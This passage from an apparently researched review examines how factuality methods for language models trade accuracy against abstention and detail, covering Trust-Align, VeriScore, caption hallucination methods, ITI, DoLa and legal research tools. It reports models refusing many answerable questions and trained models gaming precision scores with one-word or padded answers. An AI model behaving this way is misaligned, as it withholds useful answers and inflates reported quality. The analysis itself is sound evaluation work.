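Trust-Align 3B declined 395 of the 700 answerable questions. Its starting model had scored 43.2% on those 395 and 49.1% on all 700, so the refusals were only slightly better targeted than random ones. The declined questions included about half of those the starting model had answered correctly.

Training also seems to have worsened some of the answers that the two Trust-Align models still gave. Trust-Align 3B scored 52.2% on the 305 questions it attempted, and the published averages imply that its starting model scored about 57% on the same questions. For the 7B models, the same calculation gives about 65% before training and 57% after it. When each model is scored on its own attempts, accuracy looks about the same before and after training, but the starting models attempted different questions. The 3B starting model, for example, scored 50.3% on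 a much larger set.

Thakur and colleagues point out that they tested these models outside the setting they were trained for. Trust-Align trains a model to abstain whenever the documents don't state the answer, while DeclineCraft also accepts answers from memory. This mismatch explains only part of the loss. The retriever found the passage each question was written from for 91% of the answerable questions, so a missing passage can account for at most about 63 of the 395 abstentions.

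A prompt can have much the same effect as training. Giving Abstain-R1's prompt template to the untrained Qwen2.5-3B raised correct abstention from 35.7% to 75.7% and lowered attempts to 75.9%. Thakur and colleagues gave six open models one passage per question and told them to answer only from that passage. The models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones.

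### Premise denial

When asked about copper horse armor, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B replied that it "is not a recognized item in the game" and would provide 0 armor points. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial, meaning that the model asserts without support that the thing in the question doesn't exist. They don't count it as a correct abstention, because neither the model's training nor the old wiki pages can show what exists today. A program that uses the answer may accept the denial, even though a person may know that the item is new and ignore it.

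Denials arguably deserve more lenient treatment, because the prompt didn't tell the models that the game might have changed since their training, and a denial at least signals that something is wrong with the question. But some denials also include a false number or the value for a different item, as Qwen3's did.

The ranking of models depends on whether denials count as abstentions. Cohere's Command A acknowledged that it lacked the answer on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions, and the Qwen3.5 models did so on 35.1%. Counting denials as well raises the figures to 72.0% and 73.9%.

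### Retrieval and thinking

These are the averages over the 40 configurations under both rules:

| | No retrieval | One round | Repeated retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct abstention | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Correct abstention, counting denials | 49.5% | 70.2% | 63.9% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

One round of retrieval improved both abstention and accuracy. Joren and colleagues found that documents made models abstain less, but they counted abstentions over all questions, including many that the documents answered. DeclineCraft counts abstentions only on questions where the model should abstain, and its prompt gives the model a sentence to use when declining.

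In repeated retrieval, the model can request up to two more searches if it judges the passages insufficient. In a test of 1,000 questions with DeclineCraft's mix, repeated retrieval would add about six correct answers but lose about 30 correct abstentions. A score based only on accuracy would rise slightly.

In one example, GPT-OSS 120B was asked about the Sulfur Cube, a new creature with twelve variants. Without retrieval, it invented three variants. After one search, it correctly abstained. After more searches, it found the page on the Magma Cube, an older creature, and answered as if the two were the same. Retrieving ten passages at once instead of five also lowered the average rate of correct abstention across 11 models from 56.8% to 51.7%, so the extra text alone may cause some of the harm.

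Without retrieval, thinking lowered correct abstention by 14 points on average for the 13 models that could switch it on or off, and the drop was significant for eight of them. Just over half of the lost abstentions became premise denials, and the rest became attempted answers. With one round of retrieval, thinking made almost no difference on average, because correct abstention rose by 11.6 points for the six Qwen3 models and fell by 11.6 for the other seven.

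The retrieval results hold under both rules, but the result for thinking does not. Under the lenient rule, which counts denials as abstentions, thinking without retrieval raises the rate by 1.9 points on average instead of lowering it. Newer models also abstain more often than older ones under this rule because they give more denials, but not under the strict rule.

### Other kinds of unanswerable question

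DeclineCraft has one kind of unanswerable question. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets that cover six:

- the answer is unknown to anyone
- the question rests on a false premise
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the context lacks a necessary detail
- the user's intention is unclear

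The researchers measured recall, the share of questions requiring abstention on which the model abstained. The 20 models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the differences between question types are still informative. Models did well only on questions that nobody can answer, such as those about the future, with nearly perfect recall on one such dataset. Recall was close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions from which the researchers had removed all information about the patient, so the models almost always answered without it.

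The effect of training also differed by type of question. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the Tülu 3 models, which were published at successive stages of training. Fine-tuning on example responses and then on human preferences improved recall for most types, but recall fell for questions that lacked a necessary detail, dropping sharply in the first stage.

Training two models to reason also lowered their recall by 24% on average, even though their accuracy rose. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They compared reasoning models from six families with versions trained only to follow instructions, and the gap between answering correctly and abstaining correctly was larger in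 the reasoning models.

The same study provides the best evidence that abstention training can reduce accuracy on answerable questions very little. Tsvilodub and colleagues noticed that reasoning models usually identify the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but keep going. Their training rewards a correct answer or a correct abstention, and subtracts a penalty for the share of the reasoning that comes after the model first notes that something is missing. Across four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, recall rose by 17.5 points and accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 3. Accuracy fell by 9 points with a simpler penalty on length and by 2 points with no penalty.

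The type of question probably explains much of the difference from Trust-Align. Half of the test questions were grade-school math problems, and each unanswerable one was missing a number. The model can detect the omission by reading the problem, whereas on a trivia question it has to estimate whether its answer is likely to be right. The training and test questions also came from the same collections, so the model may lose more correct answers on questions from other sources.

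### When lost answers are worth accepting

The case for accepting lost answers rests on the cost of a false one. If a correct answer is worth 1 point and a false one costs k points, answering is worthwhile only when

p > k / (1 + k)

The threshold is 50% for k = 1 and 90% for k = 9. Suppose a system has 100 answers that are each 85% likely to be right. Releasing them all would give about 85 right answers and 15 wrong ones, which at k = 9 would score 85 − 9 × 15 = −50 points. The system should therefore withhold all of them, including the 85 or so that are right. When errors are penalized this heavily, a method that withheld no correct answers would almost certainly answer too often.

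By this measure, TruthRL's heavy losses on PopQA are easy to justify. Qwen3-8B lost about 9 correct answers per 100 questions and avoided about 71 false ones, a net gain for any k above 0.12. The case for Trust-Align 3B is weaker. At k = 1, and if premise denials on unanswerable questions count as false, its starting model scores about −190 on DeclineCraft's 1,000 questions and Trust-Align 3B scores about −20. That is a large improvement, but a system that never answered would score 0.

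The calculation assigns no penalty to abstentions, which is reasonable only if the user can get the answer elsewhere. If a hospital assistant declines a question about a dose, it can refer the nurse to a pharmacist, but a user with no other source goes without the answer. The right k also varies within one system, because a wrong dose does more harm than a wrong visiting hour. Selective answering can use a different threshold for each kind of question, whereas abstention training fixes the coverage of each kind in the weights.

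Some users may also lose more of these answers than others. *To Answer or to Abstain* warns that models tend to know less about minority cultures and less common languages, so a method that ties refusal to the model's ability may refuse more questions about them. The PopQA results suggest that the model would also lose a larger share of the answers it knew on these subjects.

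## Are there fewer errors because the model says less?

An abstention is easy to notice because the question goes unanswered. A model can also make fewer false statements by answering every question but leaving details out or making them vaguer. The most common score for long answers doesn't measure this loss of detail.

### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

That score, the share of supported claims, became widely used after Min, Krishna and colleagues (*FActScore*, 2023) asked language models for biographies of 183 people and had annotators check the claims against Wikipedia. The share is also called precision and equals S / T, where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. A model's score is its average precision over the biographies it agreed to write. Min and colleagues point out that a model can score higher by stating fewer facts. All three systems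 they tested were less accurate toward the end of a biography than at the beginning, so cutting off the last few sentences would have raised their scores.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) introduced VeriScore, an automatic method that many later studies use. A model extracts only the claims that evidence could confirm or refute, and checks them against web search results. If the search finds no support for a true claim, the claim counts as unsupported, like a false one. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), two people labeled 300 claims. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Evidence is probably hardest to find for obscure details, which would give vague answers a further advantage.

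### Recall and F1 at K

Suppose one model writes a biography with 10 claims, 9 of them true, and another writes one with 40 claims, 34 of them true. The short biography has higher precision, 90% against 85%, but the long one contains 25 more true claims and 5 more false ones.

Measuring what the short biography leaves out requires some idea of what it should contain. As *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains, nobody can usually list every claim that an ideal long answer would include. LongFact, a 2024 test of long answers, therefore uses a number K, the number of supported facts a user is assumed to want:

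recall at K = the smaller of S / K and 1

F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | Short biography | Long biography |
|---|---|---|
| True / false claims | 9 / 1 | 34 / 6 |
| Precision | 90% | 85% |
| F1 at K = 9 | 95% | 92% |
| F1 at K = 20 | 60% | 92% |
| F1 at K = 64 | 24% | 65% |

The short biography scores higher only if the user wants no more than nine facts. The choice of K also greatly changes a single model's score. *HalluLens* (2025) reports LongFact scores for GPT-4 Turbo of 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178.

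VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in the answers being compared, so adding a model that makes many claims can lower the other models' scores. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the set of models could change F1 at K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

F1 at K also rewards guessing. While S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (T + K), and adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being true is more than half the current F1. At K = 20, any added claim with more than a 30% chance of being true would raise the short biography's expected score. True claims beyond K don't increase recall, so the long biography could lose 14 of them and still have a recall of 1.

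*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) replaces K with a list of facts extracted from documents about the subject. A judge weights each fact by importance, and recall is the weight of the facts covered divided by the weight of all the facts on the list. Leaving out a politician's highest office therefore lowers recall more than leaving out a minor award. The quality of the list depends on the documents. In the paper's test, no model's precision on biographies exceeded 14.1%, and the retrieved evidence neither supported nor contradicted most claims.

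### Training on a factuality score

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to give more factual long answers. Instead of recall at K, they reported the number of supported claims, along with a win rate: how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. These are averages over six benchmarks:

| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
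|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning on its most precise answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then pairs of better and worse answers | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Reward for precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Reward for precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Fine-tuning raised precision by 10.9 points but removed a quarter of the supported claims. The reward for precision didn't cause this loss, probably because it divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one. A single supported claim therefore scores 0.5, while 9 supported claims out of 10 score 0.82.

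The fifth row has the best precision and the most supported claims, but the lowest win rate when GPT-4o judges the answers. The model had learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model said that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed correct facts about immigration law. Counting supported claims catches answers that are too short, but not answers padded with irrelevant facts. Adding relevance to the reward brought the win rate back above 50%.

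Amatya and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with five published methods, including the one from Chen and colleagues. Another of the five, FAITH, had the highest precision on biographies, 37.4% against 35.1% for the untrained model. But its answers averaged only 0.4 supported claims, down from 12. When the researchers counted only relevant claims, its F1 at K = 20 was 0.04, against 0.33 for the untrained model. FAITH's training data consisted of questions with very short answers, and the model learned to answer everything with one word.

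On a second set of prompts, most of FAITH's answers contained no checkable claims. Scoring those answers as zero gives a precision of 10.1%, and leaving them out gives 78.1%. The untrained model scored 61.8% and made about 20 supported claims per answer, compared with 0.1 for FAITH. A paper that left out the empty answers and reported only precision could present FAITH as a large success.

None of the five methods clearly beat the untrained model overall, but the reproductions used less training than the originals. The run that followed Chen and colleagues' set-up had only a tenth of the published number of steps, so it doesn't refute their result.

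Training can also reduce errors without removing much of the content from answers. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to mark each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to build the final answer from the reliable steps. Qwen3-8B's average F1 over five benchmarks rose from 65.6 to 70.6. Training it to abstain instead cut its F1 to 30.2, because withholding a whole answer also removes its true claims. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training a model for both precision and coverage lengthened its answers from about 100 tokens to about 700, while its precision reward rose from 0.88 to nearly 0.98. The precision figures come from the reward used in training, which is weaker evidence than a separate test.

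Vagueness is harder to measure than length. "She was born in the 1930s" and "She was born on 12 May 1931" each count as one claim, but the first is much less likely to be wrong. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) had two people rate how detailed biographies were, regardless of accuracy. After factuality training, the biographies still contained some details but were vaguer overall. The paper notes that counting claims doesn't measure how informative they are.

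### Captions that mention fewer objects

Image captions allow a more direct test, because people can list the objects in a photograph. Vision-language models, which take an image along with text, often mention objects that aren't there. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri et al., 2026) tests six methods for reducing these errors without retraining, on three 7-billion-parameter models. VCD and M3ID resemble CAD and boost the tokens that the image makes more likely. AGLA and CAAC adjust the model's attention to the image, and CEI and AFTER edit the model's internal activations.

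The researchers used two captioning benchmarks that each provide an error rate and a measure of content. CHAIR compares the objects named in a caption with those annotated in the photograph. It gives the share of captions with at least one invented object, and recall, the share of the annotated objects that the caption mentions. AMBER pairs a similar error rate with a recall measure called Cover. These are the CHAIR results for two of the models, in percent:

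| Method | LLaVA-NeXT: captions with an error | LLaVA-NeXT: recall | LLaVA-1.5: captions with an error | LLaVA-1.5: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 | 64.7 | 46.6 | 79.6 |
| VCD | 42.6 | 69.9 | 53.8 | 80.0 |
| M3ID | 40.8 | 65.2 | 56.2 | 82.2 |
| CAAC | 30.0 | 64.8 | 38.2 | 74.4 |
| CEI | 30.6 | 64.5 | 31.0 | 68.6 |
| AGLA | 29.6 | 59.4 | 55.2 | 78.2 |
| AFTER | 25.8 | 62.9 | 39.6 | 76.5 |

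Errors and content tended to rise and fall together. On LLaVA-NeXT, the correlation between them was 0.73 on CHAIR and 0.70 on AMBER. But each correlation is based on only seven data points, and without VCD the one on CHAIR drops to about 0.47. The LLaVA-1.5 results are more convincing, because all three methods that substantially reduced errors also lowered recall. CEI reduced errors the most and lowered recall by 11 points.

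Methods that reduce errors often reduce content too, but not always. Fazli and colleagues conclude that no method produced both fewer errors and more content than the unmodified model. However, they also report that CAAC and CEI preserved recall on LLaVA-NeXT, and by their own figures CAAC narrowly achieved both. It removed errors from 15 of the 500 captions and gained 0.1 points of recall. On LLaVA-1.5, CAAC lost 5.2 points of recall, so its success on one model doesn't establish that it can avoid the trade-off in general. Fazli and colleagues also acknowledge another possible exception, AFTER, which slightly lowered LLaVA-1.5's error rate on AMBER and raised Cover from 48.7% to 51.4%. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) reports a similar result for its own method on that model and benchmark, although most of the methods it was compared with lost coverage.

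A method that improves the model's perception of images should also help on questions where the model can't avoid errors by saying less. The researchers tested this on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images, divided into six categories. Only two of the 18 results on fine-grained perception improved by more than one point, and 14 got worse. With AGLA, LLaVA-1.5 gained 6.4 points in mathematics but lost 10.4 in science and technology.

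Those two changes amount to 16 and 26 questions out of 250. AGLA's mathematics score rose only from 19.6% to 26.0%, and guessing among four options would get about 25% right, so the rise is poor evidence of better mathematics. The results are evidence against a general improvement in vision, but the scores are too low and noisy to show which abilities each method harmed.

The three models are small and several years old. The researchers used each method's published default settings, even on models the method hadn't been tuned for. Newer models or better settings might give a better trade-off. The study also covers only methods applied while the model is running.

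### How much of the gain comes from stopping early?

*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Hansang Lee, 2026) asks the same question about four versions of LLaVA-1.5 that other researchers had trained on pairs of better and worse captions. All four made fewer errors and had lower recall. In one version, RLAIF-V, the share of object mentions that were false fell from 14.4% to 3.4%, and recall fell from 80.5% to 68.4%.

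To find out how much of this the original model could achieve by saying less, Lee raised the probability of its end token until its captions had the same recall as RLAIF-V's. The original model's error rate fell to about 7.7%, which reproduced 61% of RLAIF-V's gain. RLAIF-V's error rate was still 4.3 points lower at equal recall. Across two sets of photographs, early stopping reproduced between 58% and 86% of the gain for three of the four versions. The fourth had no measurable gain left at equal recall. On AMBER, where RLAIF-V lost little coverage, early stopping reproduced only 20% of its gain. This comparison works like matched coverage for abstention, but it matches recall instead of the share of questions answered.

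Stopping early doesn't fully explain the trained models' lower recall. RLAIF-V's captions were slightly longer than the original model's (93 words versus 90) but named fewer kinds of object (2.2 versus 3.2), so word counts would not have revealed the loss. When Lee lowered the probability of the end token to make three of the trained models write more, they recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost recall on CHAIR, and at least 94% of the added mentions repeated objects already in the caption. AFTER also lowered recall on LLaVA-NeXT, even though it made captions a quarter longer.

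### Pairing each error rate with a measure of content

An error rate therefore needs to appear next to a measure of relevant content from the same responses. A separate test of ability can't replace that measure because it can miss lost content. Lee found no significant change in MMStar accuracy for any of the four trained models, even though their captions had lost between 4 and 15 points of recall.

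Reporting the two numbers separately also lets readers choose their own penalty for false claims. If a mitigation had turned the long biography into the short one, it would have removed 25 true claims and 5 false ones. That is worthwhile only if a false claim does more than five times as much harm as a true one does good. This might be the case for a summary of a patient's allergies, although an omission there can be as dangerous as an error.

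OpenAI published figures of this kind for GPT-5 in 2025, using real ChatGPT conversations with web browsing:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |

Based on these figures, the thinking model made about 0.8 fewer incorrect claims per response than o3 and 0.5 fewer correct ones. Saying less can't account for most of that improvement. The main model made about 0.4 fewer incorrect claims than GPT-4o but also 0.9 fewer correct ones, so it is better overall only if avoiding an incorrect claim matters more than about 2.4 times as much as including a correct one.

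## Why do gains on general benchmarks fail to carry over to other questions and specialised fields?

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 come from real conversations, but most papers on factuality mitigations report gains on a standard benchmark. A common choice is TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions in 38 categories, including conspiracies, stereotypes and history. The questions are designed so that some people would answer them wrongly because of a false belief. The reference answer to one question is that scholars thought the Earth was round, but a model trained on human writing may repeat the misconception that they thought it was flat.

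In the multiple-choice version, the model is right if it gives its highest probability to a true answer. In the open-ended version, it writes an answer, and a judge decides separately whether the answer is true and whether it is informative. "I have no comment" counts as true, so papers usually report a score for answers that are both true and informative.

### Two methods from 2023

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) targeted errors where the model contains the right answer but writes a wrong one. The researchers trained probes on LLaMA-7B's internal activations to distinguish true answers from false ones. The best probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers.

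Inference-time intervention (ITI) uses this gap. The researchers first run true and false answers through the model and record the activations of its attention heads, small components that carry information between tokens. They keep the 48 or so heads whose probes work best. For each of these, they find the direction from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones. While the model writes, ITI shifts each chosen head along its direction at every token:

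new activation = old activation + α × σ × θ

Here θ is the direction, σ is how much activations normally vary along it, and α sets the strength. ITI raised the combined score of Alpaca, an early model fine-tuned to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, changed the decoding instead. A language model passes text through a stack of layers and normally computes token probabilities only from the last one. DoLa also computes them from earlier layers and picks the layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones. It then scores each plausible token by

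score(y) = log(p_final(y) / p_early(y))

DoLa resembles CAD, except that it contrasts two layers instead of running the model with and without a document. When the model is asked for the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" is about equally probable at every layer, while the right answer, "Olympia", becomes more probable in the later layers, so DoLa favours "Olympia". DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's combined score from 26.9% to 40.8%.

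The same paper gave early evidence that a model's truthfulness score can rise while it refuses more often. Contrastive decoding, which subtracts the token scores of a weaker model, raised LLaMA-33B's share of true answers from 62.5% to 81.5%. But refusals rose from 38.1% to 62.7% of answers, and the combined score rose by only 5 points. DoLa lowered the share of true answers to 56.4% but did much better on the combined score, because it cut refusals to 8.2%.

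### Stricter tests on newer models

LLaMA-7B and Alpaca are long obsolete, and later models start from much higher scores. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) examines whether such methods still help. It covers 15 methods and five models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, though not in every combination. The methods include DoLa, ITI, contrastive decoding, simple changes to decoding settings, adapters (small trained add-ons), and prompts that make the model reason or criticise its own answer. The benchmarks are TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and HaluEval QA, a test of hallucination in question answering.

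Sun applied six controls:

- training the adapters on questions from a different benchmark
- using two judges and several versions of the judge's instructions
- comparing each method with simple changes to decoding settings
- scoring answers of similar length, and answers that aren't refusals, separately
- computing confidence intervals
- repeating runs with different random seeds

The main example is TRACE-LD, an adapter that adjusts token scores as the model generates text. Under the usual conditions, it appeared to raise Llama-3-8B's combined score on TruthfulQA by 7.5 points. Under the controls, the score on all 817 questions fell by 2.0 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −4.9 to +1.1, so the adapter may have had no effect, but a gain near 7.5 points is very unlikely. It corrected 72 wrong answers but introduced errors in 88 others, about 18% of those the baseline got right.

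On a smaller sample of 100 questions, TRACE-LD still appeared to gain 1 point. When Sun excluded refusals, that became a loss of 2.2 points, so the small gain probably reflected a change in when the model refused. Contrastive decoding had the same problem on a larger scale. As its strength increased, the share of true answers rose from 84% to 93%, but the share of informative answers fell from 76% to 42%, and the combined score fell from 66% to 40%. DoLa and ITI also failed to beat ordinary greedy decoding at any setting tested, although the differences were small.

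Chain-of-thought prompting, which instructs the model to reason before it answers, did much better. These are the changes from greedy decoding, in points:

| Model and method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval QA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, TRACE-LD | −2.0 | −5.8 | −1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, self-critique | +3.1 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, chain-of-thought | +12.0 | +19.4 | +5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TRACE-LD | +3.9 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
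| Qwen2.5-7B, self-critique | +5.9 | +30.5 | +0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chain-of-thought | −0.6 | +29.5 | +16.0 |

Sun summarises the benefit of chain-of-thought as 5.6 to 19 points, but that range covers only the Llama model. Qwen's results range from −0.6 to +29.5 points. A developer who had tested Qwen only on TruthfulQA would have rejected a prompt that greatly improved results on the other two benchmarks. Testing on a single benchmark can therefore lead developers to reject a good method as well as accept a bad one. Longer answers don't explain the gain, at least for Llama on TruthfulQA. There, a version of the prompt that asked for brief answers scored 75% with answers less than half as long as the baseline's.

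The study has several weak points. Sun rewrote DoLa and ITI because the official DoLa code doesn't work with Llama 3, and a flaw in the new code could lower the scores. Many comparisons used only 100 or 200 questions. Self-critique gained 12 points on 100 questions but only 3.1 on the full set. Chain-of-thought's 12-point gain came from 200 questions, so it may shrink too. The two judges also disagreed widely about how much TRACE-LD lowered the score.

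The evidence on leaked test questions is hard to reconcile. Sun attributes the 7.5-point gain to training on TruthfulQA questions that made up 27% of the test. But in a separate experiment, the same overlap lowered the score by 1.5 points, while training with no overlap raised it by 1.0 to 1.5. Stricter testing clearly didn't reproduce the large gain, but the study doesn't establish that leaked questions caused it.

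### Retrieval in legal research

Retrieval has had more success than these decoding methods on general questions, and companies have sold it to lawyers as a cure for hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations. To check such claims, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compared GPT-4 answering without documents with three products: LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. They publicly registered their 202 questions before the test, so they couldn't choose questions according to the results.

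The questions fall into four types:

- general research, such as bar exam questions or "What are the four fair use factors?"
- questions that depend on the jurisdiction or date, such as whether a recent ruling has changed the law in one federal circuit
- false premises, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels
- factual recall, such as who wrote an opinion or in what year a court decided a case

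Legal experts graded whether each response was correct and, if so, whether its citations supported it. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained any false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. For example, a response that correctly said the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, an unrelated case, would count as a hallucination. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

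This definition is stricter than a count of false answers, and it suits lawyers because they need to cite authority. It also penalises long responses, since one false sentence counts against the whole response. Westlaw's responses averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, which may explain part of the difference between them.

The journal version, *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), lists the counts for each task. They give these overall results:

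| | GPT-4 | Lexis+ AI | Practical Law | Westlaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 49% | 65% | 20% | 42% |
| Incomplete | 8% | 18% | 63% | 25% |
| Hallucinated | 43% | 17% | 17% | 33% |
| Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete responses | 47% | 21% | 46% | 44% |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI and Practical Law had the same hallucination rate, but Practical Law draws only on articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers and gave an incomplete response to most questions. Among complete responses, only Lexis+ AI's are clearly more reliable than GPT-4's.

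### Where the legal tools improved on GPT-4

The hallucination rates also vary by type of question:

| Question type | Questions | GPT-4 | Lexis+ AI | Practical Law | Westlaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | 43% | 20% | 14% | 34% |
| Jurisdiction or date | 70 | 49% | 19% | 26% | 41% |
| False premise | 22 | 9% | 18% | 5% | 23% |
| Factual recall | 30 | 57% | 3% | 13% | 17% |

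Westlaw is the most useful comparison because it appears to run on GPT-4, which makes GPT-4 a rough baseline. Westlaw hallucinated on 21 fewer questions than GPT-4. Factual recall accounts for 12 of those 21, though it makes up only 15% of the test. Westlaw reduced hallucinations there without giving more correct answers. It answered only 2 of the 30 recall questions accurately, compared with GPT-4's 9, and gave incomplete responses to 23. On the other 172 questions, the hallucination rate fell only from 41% for GPT-4 to 35% for Westlaw.

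Westlaw did worse than GPT-4 on some tasks. It hallucinated on 9 of 20 questions about well-established legal rules, compared with 1 for GPT-4, and on 14 of 30 questions taken from Supreme Court cases decided between 2000 and 2019, compared with 7. Westlaw did better where the law was disputed or had recently changed. It hallucinated on 6 of 19 questions about disagreements between federal appeals courts, compared with 12 for GPT-4, and on 6 of 11 questions about recent changes in the law, compared with 9.

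This resembles the PopQA results, in which retrieval helped least on subjects the model already knew well. GPT-4 had probably seen the fair use factors many times in training. The pattern is only suggestive, though, because the researchers consider the task groups too small for meaningful standard errors, and these tasks stand out only after seeing the counts. Westlaw also differs from plain GPT-4 in its instructions and perhaps its model version, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval.

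### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study did not test Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) objected that the researchers had still quoted a Thomson Reuters executive's claim about that product, that retrieval cuts hallucinations "to nearly zero". Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access three times. It granted access after the first version appeared, and the product then did worse than the one they had already tested.

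LexisNexis responded that its own data pointed to a much lower rate, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). Thomson Reuters reported about 90% accuracy for AI-Assisted Research in its internal tests, where two lawyers graded each answer and a third settled disagreements. The company suggested that the study found more errors partly because it included types of question that customers rarely or never ask.

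The mix of question types can't explain this gap alone, though it can change an average. Westlaw's accuracy was 45% on general research, 44% on questions about jurisdiction or date, 73% on false premises and 7% on factual recall, and no weighting of these four numbers gives 90%. The company's questions must have been easier within each type, or its grading more lenient, or both. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that their own questions are deliberately hard and aren't a sample of what lawyers ask.

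Differences in grading may well account for much of the gap. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024), who runs Westlaw's product management, prefers "errors" because people often use "hallucination" only for fabrications. A tool that cites real cases but misstates what they decided would do well under that narrow definition but badly under the study's broader one.

### Later products

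The study's error rates from 2024 are a poor guide to how often current tools fail. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study doesn't cover Lexis' Protégé, released in January 2025, or Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that error rates have fallen fairly consistently with each generation of models.

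The most relevant later test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), compared three specialised legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on 200 questions about US law. Accuracy made up half of the score. All four AI products beat the lawyers and scored within four points of each other, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). So on average, the legal products had little or no advantage over ChatGPT, a general chatbot.

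The AI products still struggled with questions that span several jurisdictions (*AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*). The test also can't measure how far the 2024 products have improved, because the market leaders are missing from it (Legal IT Insider, *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*).

### Different kinds of error

A method can fail to transfer because it corrects one kind of error and the model makes another kind on the new questions. ITI was built for cases where the model already contains the right answer, as it plausibly does for common misconceptions. But moving activations toward "truth" can't supply a court ruling that wasn't in the model's training data.

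Even in DoLa's original results, the effect varied by benchmark. For LLaMA-7B, the largest gain was 13.9 points, in the combined score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about misconceptions. Scores rose by about 4 points on FACTOR, which tests whether a model prefers factual continuations of a text, and on StrategyQA, whose questions need several steps of reasoning. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, the score fell by 0.3 points. The tests use different scales, so these changes aren't directly comparable.

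CAD's gains likewise depended on the kind of conflict, and the effects of abstention training on the kind of unanswerable question.

### Tuning on the benchmark's own questions

ITI and DoLa, both from 2023, used TruthfulQA questions to choose their settings. ITI also used them to find its directions, and DoLa to decide which layers to contrast. The researchers tested on held-back questions, which prevents simple memorisation, but these came from the same writers and concerned the same kind of misconception.

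ITI's own transfer test is evidence against a purely benchmark-specific effect. With directions learned from TruthfulQA, LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice accuracy changed as follows:

| Benchmark | Without ITI | With ITI | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 25.7% | 28.8% | +3.1 |
| Natural Questions | 46.6% | 51.3% | +4.7 |
| TriviaQA | 89.6% | 91.1% | +1.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 35.7% | 40.2% | +4.5 |

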